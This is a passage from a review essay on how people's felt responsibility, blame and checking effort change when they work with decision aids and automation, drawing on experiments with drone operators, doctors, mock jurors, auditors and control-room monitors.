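The model quantifies the earlier point that a person who feels less responsible when using a good aid may be judging her part accurately. An ideal student with hard rectangles and the 87 per cent aid would have had a share of only 12 per cent, and would have been right to think she contributed little. To find a bias, a researcher would have to show that felt responsibility falls further than the person's actual share. This is hard to show directly because a seven-point rating and a percentage have no common unit. It would be better to keep the person's share the same and vary only whether she regards the aid as a partner or a tool.

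An accurate feeling of low responsibility can still lead to overreliance. In the earlier illustration, suppose that the 95 per cent aid never marks a sound board, and that the inspector scraps every board it marks and checks all the others. Her share of the decisions is then only about 7 per cent, yet her checks still save more than they cost. She could correctly feel that the aid settles nearly everything and still wrongly conclude that checking is a waste of time. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed fault, which the formula leaves out.

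### When reliance comes first

Now suppose the inspector stops checking unmarked boards because she is tired. She then scraps what the robot marks and passes everything else, so her share drops from 7 per cent to zero. If a researcher asked her at the end of the day, she might well say she had not felt very responsible for the boards. The researcher would have found what the diffusion proposal predicts, an inspector who checks little and feels little responsibility. But she feels less responsible because she stopped checking, which is the reverse of the cause and effect in the proposal.

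Under the formula, relying on an aid reduces a person's causal share. Douer and Meyer's experiments are consistent with the idea that it also reduces how responsible she feels. Students rated their contribution after they had finished with each aid, and the ratings partly reflected how much they had relied on it. Before the researchers took students' opinions of the aid into account, measured share explained about a third of the effect of the experimental conditions on the ratings in the first experiment and about half in the second. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not vary how much students relied on a given aid and the ratings were largely about reliance. Experiments that restrict a person's options come closer to a proper test because they change her influence directly.

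Cause and effect could also run both ways. An inspector who stops checking because she is tired might come to feel that the robot is responsible for checking the boards, and so not resume once she has rested. But having a small share in a decision does not always make people do less. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who realise how little they contribute may lose motivation, or may interfere more than they should in order to feel involved. The students with hard rectangles and the 87 per cent aid did interfere too much, though perhaps only because they overestimated their ability at the task.

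The Berlin researchers and Douer and Meyer both asked people to rate how responsible they felt at the end of the task. Those ratings cannot show whether people stopped checking because they felt less responsible or felt less responsible because they had stopped checking. To find out, researchers would need to measure felt responsibility before people have had a chance to rely on the aid, or change that feeling deliberately and see whether checking changes too.

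## How loss of choice and control changes felt responsibility

To test whether a machine lowers felt responsibility, some researchers let it take choices away from people and then ask them how responsible they feel. Others measure how close together in time an act and its effect seem to people, or give people a chance to cheat through a machine. Most of these experiments measure feelings or honesty rather than how much people check the machine's output, so they don't show whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

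### Cummings's moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. Cummings worried about this most in weapons and medical systems.

Cummings argues that distance makes harm easier to put out of mind, because an officer who redirects a missile from 1,000 miles away sees symbols on a screen instead of people. She also objected to the help feature of one military planning tool, a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning an attack feel more like a game.

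When a system acts with little human input and gives little feedback, its users may start to see it as an agent with a will of its own. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their automation. Cummings reasoned that responsibility can diffuse to a computer that seems like an agent, as it does to other people in a group, and that a computer that is usually right can also come to seem like an authority. Her example was APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but an overworked doctor who had often seen it be right might come to feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support.

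Cummings ran no experiment of her own, and much of the evidence she cites is about distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 per cent when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. But no machine shared the decision in either case. Working after a robot does not move a circuit-board inspector any farther from the customer whose ventilator fails, so distance cannot explain why she would feel less responsible than when she works alone.

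Cummings based the claim about agency on the hypothetical APACHE case and another team's interviews with 29 male computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But people who blame a computer for its errors may not feel less responsible for what they do with it.

### Choosing from six actions, or from one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people about their own responsibility after they oversaw a delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights. In each video, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

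A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The right action was always available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, and rated the responsibility of the system and its developer in the same way.

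People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but in their results section they report a significant effect, with a difference between the groups with one and six options. The number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in ranked ratings of people's own responsibility, but only about 4 per cent for the AI's (each reported test statistic divided by 273, the number of participants minus one). People who felt less responsible therefore did not clearly attribute that responsibility to the AI instead.

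Ratings of felt responsibility did not follow people's actual share of the decision. If each action is open equally often and people choose at random among the open ones, their share by Douer and Meyer's formula would be 1 with six options, 0.77 with four, 0.39 with two and 0 with one. Felt responsibility fell only when the options went from two to one. People with one open action would be right to feel that they contribute little, since they can only accept it or do nothing.

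The ratings did not depend on people's influence over the final crash either, since nobody could have prevented it. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have some meaningful choice left, and they warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices instead. Their tenth situation suggests that even a pseudo-choice can make people feel responsible, because people who could choose among several useless actions felt more responsible than people who had only one.

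However, the groups also differed in accuracy before the final crash. In the first nine situations, people with one option were right more often than everyone else, because the only action available to them was the correct one. The other three groups were about equally accurate. By the end, many people with a choice had probably crashed drones they could have saved. If they were thinking of those crashes when they answered, they may have felt more responsible because they had made mistakes rather than because they had been free to choose.

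Most decision aids recommend an action without forbidding the others. The inspector can pass or scrap any board, whatever the robot has marked, so she is more like the participants with two options than those with one. This evidence suggests she would feel about as responsible as someone with more freedom. Advice she can reject might still make her feel less responsible, but the drone study did not test that, or whether people checked less. Participants with one option decided faster, but they also had fewer actions to compare, so their speed does not show that they checked less.

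In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied military cadets who played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Faas and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences people's decisions in morally difficult situations, but such influence does not necessarily mean that people feel less responsible.

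### Sense of agency and intentional binding

The sense of agency is the experience of causing something through one's own action. A driver has it when she turns the wheel and the car turns, but a passenger who told her to turn probably does not, although he may accept responsibility if they get lost. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the feeling of agency, which comes without reflection, from the judgement of agency, which a person forms by considering whether she caused something. It describes moral responsibility as a further evaluation, in which people compare their actions with social norms.

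Questionnaires capture only what people conclude on reflection. If responsibility can diffuse without a person noticing, researchers also need a measure that does not rely on self-report. Many use intentional binding, which Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) explain in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its clear effect as closer together in time than they were, but when the movement is involuntary, the gap tends to seem longer than it was.

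Suppose a woman presses a key, hears a tone half a second later, and estimates the gap at 430 milliseconds. Then a device pushes her finger onto the key, the tone follows after the same delay, and she estimates 520 milliseconds. Researchers would take the shorter estimate as a sign that she had a stronger sense of agency when she pressed the key herself.

Psychologists disagree about what the compressed gap measures. Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*, treat it as a measure of causal attribution. On this reading, the gap shrinks because the woman perceives the key press as the cause of the tone, whether or not she feels any control.

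The evidence is mixed on whether binding, as a measure of agency, tracks what people report about causing things. Silver and colleagues cite research in which feelings and judgements of agency were correlated, only weakly correlated, or unrelated. Defenders of the measure can reply that feelings and judgements are different things, so they need not agree. But then weaker binding does not show that a person would rate herself as less responsible, which is a problem for anyone who uses binding to support the diffusion proposal.

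Hayashida and colleagues applied the measure to diffusion between people. They analysed data from 19 participants who pressed a key, either alone or at the same moment as the experimenter, and then heard a tone. Its pitch indicated whether an absent third person had lost nothing, 1 yen or 200 yen. When the loss was nothing or 1 yen, the experimenter's participation made no difference to how long the gap between key press and tone seemed. Compared with no loss, a 200 yen loss made the gap seem about 60 milliseconds shorter when participants acted alone, but about 40 milliseconds longer when they acted with the experimenter. They also reported feeling guiltier about the 200 yen loss when they had acted alone.

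This is close to what diffusion of responsibility predicts, because sharing the act had an effect only when the harm was serious. Participants either felt less in control or connected the key press less closely with the tone, depending on how one interprets binding. However, the partner was a person sitting beside them, so the result does not show that a machine would have the same effect.

### More automation, less sense of agency

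In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues compared four levels of automation in a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised the flight. When another aircraft appeared in their path, they or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out.

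| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | None needed |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the conflict had been resolved, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

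The delay seemed longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation. At the three lower levels, participants always pressed the button themselves and faced the same delays. Yet the delay seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also entered it. People's sense of agency therefore seems to depend on how much they contributed before the final press. An inspector who clicks "confirm" on a robot's verdict might similarly feel that she had less to do with it than if she had reached it herself.

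The effect did not appear at the shortest delay. At the longer ones, people with less to do may simply have paid more attention to the passing time, which could make it seem longer. The two measures correlated strongly within individuals (−0.84 on average), which Berberian and colleagues take as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation covers only four levels of automation, and both measures varied with how much the person did. They could correlate even if one measured agency and the other measured the perception of causes.

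The falling ratings were also accurate, since participants did contribute less. Nobody asked them how responsible they felt for the aircraft. A person who only presses the final button might feel that she hardly caused the turn but still feel fully responsible for avoiding a collision.

The sense of agency also seems to weaken gradually as people have fewer options. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on agency, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, intermediate with a medium number and weakest with one. The drone study found no such gradual decline in felt responsibility. So a person may feel less and less that she is causing an outcome while still accepting responsibility for it.

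### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In the second of two online experiments, they analysed data from 47 people playing a simple game. A player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost ten points. In one condition, players chose the direction with the arrow keys and the computer repeated it. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

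The researchers found binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. They concluded that players felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Because they first adjusted the estimates for the length of each gap, the difference in binding between the two gaps is firmer evidence than the finding that one showed binding and the other did not. An earlier experiment with 35 people, which had an extra beep between the key press and the voice, was inconclusive about the computer's first action.

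Choosing the direction did not affect binding, but it strongly affected how far players said they had caused the movement. They mostly said they had caused it when they chose the direction and won points. When the computer chose, they mostly said they had not caused it, whether they won or lost. These judgements fit the drone ratings, since in both experiments people claimed outcomes as their own when they had been able to choose.

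People can also lack a feeling of control over the final outcome when they act through another person instead of a computer. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one person's key press prompted another person to press a key. The leaders showed binding for the follower's action but not for its result. The game had no condition in which players moved the character directly, so its results don't establish that the computer took away a feeling of control they would otherwise have had.

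Didion and colleagues suggest adding "friction" to interfaces so that people stop to consider their responsibility for what they tell a computer to do. But if binding does measure the feeling of agency, the friction might change only what people conclude when they reflect. A worker could then acknowledge her responsibility whenever the interface prompted her, without feeling any more involved between prompts.

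### Sharing an error with an AI or a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people took more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was another person. If people shared responsibility with a machine as they do with a person, they should feel about equally responsible with either partner.

In one study, 296 people imagined working at a bank, evaluating loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. They then read that an internal audit had found their team responsible for lending customers more than they could repay. On a slider from 0 to 100, they divided the responsibility between themselves and their partner. On average, they gave themselves 59 points when the partner was an AI and 48 when it was a colleague. In another study by the same researchers, about discriminatory lending,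 the figures were 48 and 41.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by saying that people see an AI as working within limits set by other people, so they think the human had more autonomy, or freedom to act differently. In a further study, participants read about an employee and judged how responsible he was. They saw him as more autonomous when he was paired with an AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they gave him. This supports the objection that responsibility does not diffuse to a machine as it does to a person, because a machine is not enough of a partner.

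An AI could still reduce felt responsibility, but by less than a colleague does. The studies don't rule this out, because none asked people to imagine making the error alone. In the first example, the average participant left 41 of the 100 points to the AI. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI, perhaps because some people saw it as a teammate and others as a tool. All the participants judged an imagined error after the fact, so their answers may not match how responsible they would feel while processing real applications.

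### Leaving the cheating to a machine

People can also hand a decision to a machine because they would rather not make it themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every dot reported, which gave them an incentive to lie. Some reported the results themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

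| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study of 801 other people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

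Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating troubles people less when they do not have to spell it out. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to state that the machine should report a 2 as, say, a 6. Someone using the dial only has to turn it towards profit, and can tell herself that she never asked for a lie. Part of the drop in honesty may come from the scales themselves, because only one of the dial's seven settings stood for full accuracy. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

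The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and there was no evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more. A version about taxes found a small difference, with people intending machines to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent. Participants also answered questions about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. The experiments therefore show that people become less honest, but not that this is because they feel less responsible.

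*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* examines responsibility more directly. In its experiment, people decided how much money to transfer to somebody else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave less, and those who held it more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have involved the AI because they thought it could take responsibility, or they may have held it responsible afterwards to excuse what they had done.

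In both experiments, participants could gain from a machine's decision that was dishonest or left someone else worse off. The inspector does not want to let a cracked capacitor through, though she saves effort by not looking for it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) raises the possibility that people who see an AI as the real decision maker will follow its recommendations without scrutiny. The die-roll experiments cannot test this, because participants already knew what they had rolled and had no advice to check.

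## How blame is shared after a person follows or overrides advice

People may follow an aid partly because they expect it to take some of the blame if things go wrong. To find out whether it does, researchers ask onlookers, often in the role of jurors, to judge somebody who followed or overrode an aid's advice. The verdict depends on what the person did and on whether the advice was right. For an inspector who can only pass or scrap a board, there are four cases:

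| | The robot was wrong | The robot was right |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Bad result. Onlookers blame her about as much as if she had worked alone, or less. | Good result. Onlookers may give her less credit than if she had worked alone. |
| She overrode it | Good result. Researchers have paid this case little attention. | Bad result. Onlookers blame her about as much as if she had worked alone, or more. |

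Overreliance leads to bad results when a person follows a robot's wrong advice. But the blame for overriding right advice can influence her just as much, because she has to decide before she knows whether the robot is right. If onlookers blame her more for a mistaken override than for a mistaken agreement, she has a reason to agree with the robot even if they don't shift any of her blame to it.

### Punishment after selfish advice

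In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured blame with real money. Sixty people chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some first read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 to choose the selfish or the generous option. The rest read no advice. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each combination, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of her own points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

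| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing people who had chosen selfishly without any advice. Compared with that, following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference, and the sample was large enough that a difference of one point would very probably have shown up.

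Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), with 50 meaning that they shared it equally. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so evaluators left most of the responsibility with the decision-maker and assigned slightly more to a human adviser than to an AI. This is consistent with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people keep more responsibility alongside an AI, but the difference is only about two points and comes from an exploratory analysis.

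Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small for evaluators to pay to act on. They also point out that evaluators used the scale to weigh the decision-maker against the adviser, but could punish only the decision-maker. An evaluator thinking only about her might not have considered where the advice came from.

Going against advice may in itself annoy onlookers, even when the person does the decent thing. Evaluators spent slightly more points punishing people who had given to the charity against selfish advice (2.2) than people who had given without advice (1.9).

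Selfish advice differs from a robot's mistake because the decision-makers knew exactly what each option would do and had nothing to check. Onlookers might blame a person less for being misled by an aid, or more if the person could have found the error by checking.

### Doctors who follow or override a decision aid

Medical studies come closer to the inspector's situation because the advice in them can be wrong. In Pezzo and Pezzo's *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor's decision that had turned out badly. The doctor had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, overridden it, or not used one. Participants found less fault with a doctor who had agreed with the aid or followed it than with one who had not used an aid. They blamed a doctor who had overridden the aid about as much as one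 who had not used one.

The doctor who followed the aid against his own opinion dropped a doubt, as people do in the strong form of automation bias, but readers still blamed him less than a doctor who had made the mistake alone. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers, so future doctors may know that following an aid offers some protection from blame.

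In a smaller experiment in the same paper, an aid made readers rate a doctor's decision less negatively after a bad outcome and less positively after a good one, so the doctor seems to share both blame and credit with the aid. In the four experiments in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students and patients always gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid. Ability is different from blame, so a doctor who uses an aid could look less able and still be safer from a lawsuit. The finding may also be out of date, since *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (2023) cites newer research in which people appreciated professionals who used diagnostic aids.

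The same three researchers tested blame more directly by sending a DVD of a mock malpractice trial to a national sample of adults. The doctor had to decide whether to operate for possible appendicitis. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), they reported that using an aid did not change how often jurors found him at fault. But jurors who did find him at fault punished him more if he had defied the aid than if he had followed it. The evidence about verdicts is unsettled, because an earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), apparently describes the same trial but reported that defying an aid that pointed to appendicitis also made a finding of fault more likely. The evidence about punishment is limited because it comes only from the 249 of 655 jurors who found the doctor at fault, and those jurors may have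 differed between the versions of the trial.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who was treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Here are the averages, arranged by the dose the doctor gave:

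| Dose given | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

With the same dose and the same harm, doctors were rated 1.22 points better in either row when the AI supported their choice than when it opposed it. Giving the standard dose instead of the larger one improved the rating by only 0.68 points. Following the AI mattered more than keeping to standard care, which some legal scholars had expected to be safest for doctors. Every doctor in the experiment had an AI, so the results cannot show whether its support lowered the blame below what a doctor working alone would have received, or whether its opposition raised it.

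### Radiologists and the "AI penalty"

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues included the missing comparison. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain.

| What participants read | Approximate share who sided with the patient |
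|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection. The difference between 56 and 50 per cent was not statistically significant, according to Xi and Shroff's summary, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). But she fared much worse when the AI had found the bleed. Pezzo and Pezzo found nearly the reverse, with blame reduced by following the aid and not increased by overriding it. The studies differ in too many ways to explain the contrast, though people may expect more of a machine now than they did in 2006.

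Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and forget that it makes errors, which would explain why participants blamed the radiologist less after learning the AI's error rate. They may also have inferred from the error rate that such bleeds are hard to see, making her mistake seem more excusable. If so, hearing that a second radiologist had also missed the bleed might have had the same effect. Less blame for the person doesn't necessarily mean that any blame has moved to the machine.

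### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft.

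Elish's claim is compatible with the finding that following an aid reduces blame. Pezzo and Pezzo compared a doctor who had an aid with one who did not, whereas Elish compares the blame people receive with the control they had. Suppose onlookers blame an inspector a fifth less for a faulty board if the robot passed it first. If the robot also does 95 per cent of the work, she keeps most of the blame despite losing nearly all of her influence over the result.

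The cheese factory that Douer and colleagues studied is a better example of a crumple zone than any of the medical studies, because most of the staff there held an operator responsible although his calculated share of the responsibility was zero. The experiments on doctors are less useful because participants judged only the doctor. When they found less fault with him, they may have blamed the aid, its manufacturer, the hospital or nobody. Participants also judged written or filmed cases, where the doctor's control over the outcome was much clearer than it is after a real accident.

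Some doctors expect to bear the blame even when they rely on AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about AI in psychiatry, one physician said that if a psychiatrist simply trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Others were less sure whether liability would fall on them, their institution or the developer. People may also underestimate how much onlookers will blame them, since the actors in Douer and Meyer's paired experiment tended to blame the aid for bad outcomes.

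### Defensive compliance

A doctor who expects to be blamed for a bad outcome whether she follows or overrides the aid may still prefer to follow it, because a mistaken override would be harder to defend. This defensive compliance does not require her to feel any less responsible for the patient. She may check the aid's advice carefully, conclude that it is probably wrong, and follow it anyway.

Tobia and colleagues cite a 2019 law review article that warns of "tort-induced over-reliance" on machine learning. Tort law is the law under which patients sue for negligence. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, doctors could come under growing pressure to rely on AI. Most legal experts still hold a doctor responsible for a decision she makes with an AI's help, but if using such tools becomes standard care, she may also be liable for ignoring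 them.

The best evidence that people act on such fears comes from auditing. Some accounting firms introduced decision aids partly to create a standard they believed they could defend in court (Jennings, Kneer and Reckers, 1993, *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*). In an experiment with 118 audit practitioners, auditors relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008, *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*).

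*Auditors decision aids*, a seminar abstract about the same or a closely related experiment, adds that the aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. The auditors who relied on it heavily had little confidence in their final decisions, but they believed that relying on the aid would help them defend themselves in court. This is hard to explain by trust in the aid's superior judgement, because people who trusted it should have felt more confident. It fits defensive compliance well, though the auditors gave their reasons afterwards and might have been justifying what they had done.

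McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, express the idea mathematically. In their model, a recommendation can change how much an error costs the decision-maker, as well as what she believes. A simplified version shows how this differs from diffusion. Let *p* be the chance that a board is faulty, *A* the cost of scrapping a sound board, and *B* the cost of passing a faulty one. The inspector should scrap the board when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which is the same as:

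p > A ÷ (A + B)

Suppose the robot recommends passing a board, but a shadow beside a capacitor makes her think there is a 25 per cent chance of a crack. A closer look would show whether there is one. The table shows what three inspectors would do if they could not take a closer look, and how much the look would be worth to each of them.

| Inspector | Cost to her of scrapping a sound board | Cost to her of passing a faulty board | Scraps the board if *p* is above | Decision at 25% | Value of a closer look |
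|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every loss in full | 250 | 1,000 | 20% | Scrap | 0.75 × 250 = 187.50 |
| Counts half the loss from a missed fault | 250 | 500 | 33% | Pass | 0.25 × 500 = 125 |
| Expects a reprimand for a mistaken override | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | Pass | 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 |

The inspector who discounts the loss and the one who fears a reprimand would pass the same boards, so nobody could tell them apart from those decisions. But the one who fears a reprimand has the most reason to look closely, because finding a crack would let her scrap the board without risking a reprimand, while the one who discounts the loss has the least. If looking closely took time and effort worth 150, only the inspector who discounts the loss would skip it.

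The difference depends on how conclusive the check is. If a closer look could only raise the fearful inspector's estimate from 25 to 30 per cent, she would pass the board either way, so she would have no reason to look. Looking might even put her at risk if it left a record that she had seen something suspicious and passed the board anyway. A fearful person can also avoid the aid's advice. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues found that describing a doctor as having an aid available but never consulting it did not significantly change how competent people thought he was.

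A visible check can make an override easier to defend. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a 2026 follow-up to the radiology experiment. In the follow-up, the AI found an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found the radiologist liable if she had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent did if she had read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment. Fear of blame can therefore be a reason to check more. It may not help where overreliance is the danger, though, because nobody yet knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI has also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

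### Advice as cover

People sometimes want advice to share responsibility for a decision. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer proposed this as one of three motives for accepting advice, along with a reluctance to refuse help and a wish to judge better. They found that people gave more weight to advice when the judgement was more important, and interpreted this as a sign of sharing responsibility. But people also have more reason to want the right answer when a decision is important, so the wish to judge better could have the same effect.

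A machine may be a poor choice of adviser for someone who wants to share responsibility. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers with this motive preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people felt they shared responsibility equally with a human or an AI adviser. The managers may have been thinking about whom others would blame, while the people in the experiment reported their own feelings.

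Judges who set bail have a particular reason to want protection from blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas nobody will ever know if she detains someone who would have done no harm. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions in Kentucky made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the damage to a judge's reputation if the defendant reoffends.

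Such a judge resembles the inspector in the illustration who counts half the loss, since the recommendation reduces the blame she can expect for an error. She might therefore examine the case less carefully, even while feeling fully responsible for the defendant and the public. A finding that people check less when a recommendation protects them from blame would not show whether they felt less responsible or only expected less blame. More lenient decisions are not necessarily overreliance either. If fear of a visible mistake had led judges to detain too many people, the recommendation may have moved their decisions closer to those they would have made without that fear.

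## Experiments on effort when a machine shares the task

To show that people loaf beside a machine, researchers need to measure their effort with and without it, and rule out that they ease off simply because the machine does its job well. Hardly any experiments do both. In the best-controlled experiments, two people watch the same machine, so the experiments test whether people loaf beside another person, not beside a machine.

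### Two people monitoring one machine

High-risk industries often have two people make the same check, although there is little evidence that two catch more errors than one. The idea comes from engineering, where two independent components that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred. But people who know about each other are not independent. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers, for example, had a good reason to make less effort, because they could see that the first person had left little to find.

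Other experiments remove that reason by hiding the partner's work. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process cross-checked it less often than people who believed they were alone, and they had a higher risk of omission errors. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports a similar result among 46 people.

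In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's experiment, 36 people, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to exchange coolant, and monitored an automated process that reported on one reaction chamber after another. To cross-check a report fully, participants had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

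The researchers told some participants that they were working alone on all three jobs. They told the others that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same process, and that only the pair's joint result would count. If either partner caught an error, both would get credit. The automation made no mistakes in 144 chambers, though the researchers had warned everyone that it might.

| Who did the checking | Chambers fully cross-checked, out of 144 | Share |
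|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 125.00 | 87% |

Two people who each checked 78 per cent of the chambers independently would together have covered about 95 per cent. The pairs covered 87 per cent, so loafing removed roughly half of what a second person could have added. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person added no reliability at all, because the difference between 87 and 78 per cent was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, though, they could easily have missed a real gain of nine points.

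Both groups watched the same faultless system, so trust in the aid does not explain why people with a partner checked it less. This result is the closest the research comes to isolating loafing in people who check a machine.

It is much less clear that felt responsibility contributed to the reduced checking among people with a partner. Participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 4, with the statement that they were solely responsible for the monitoring. The median was 4 among people working alone and 1.5 among people with a partner, so participants had understood the instructions. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how liable they felt for the task or how motivated they were to do it well. A four-point scale given to 36 people at the end of a session could well miss a modest drop, so the ratings don't rule diffusion out.

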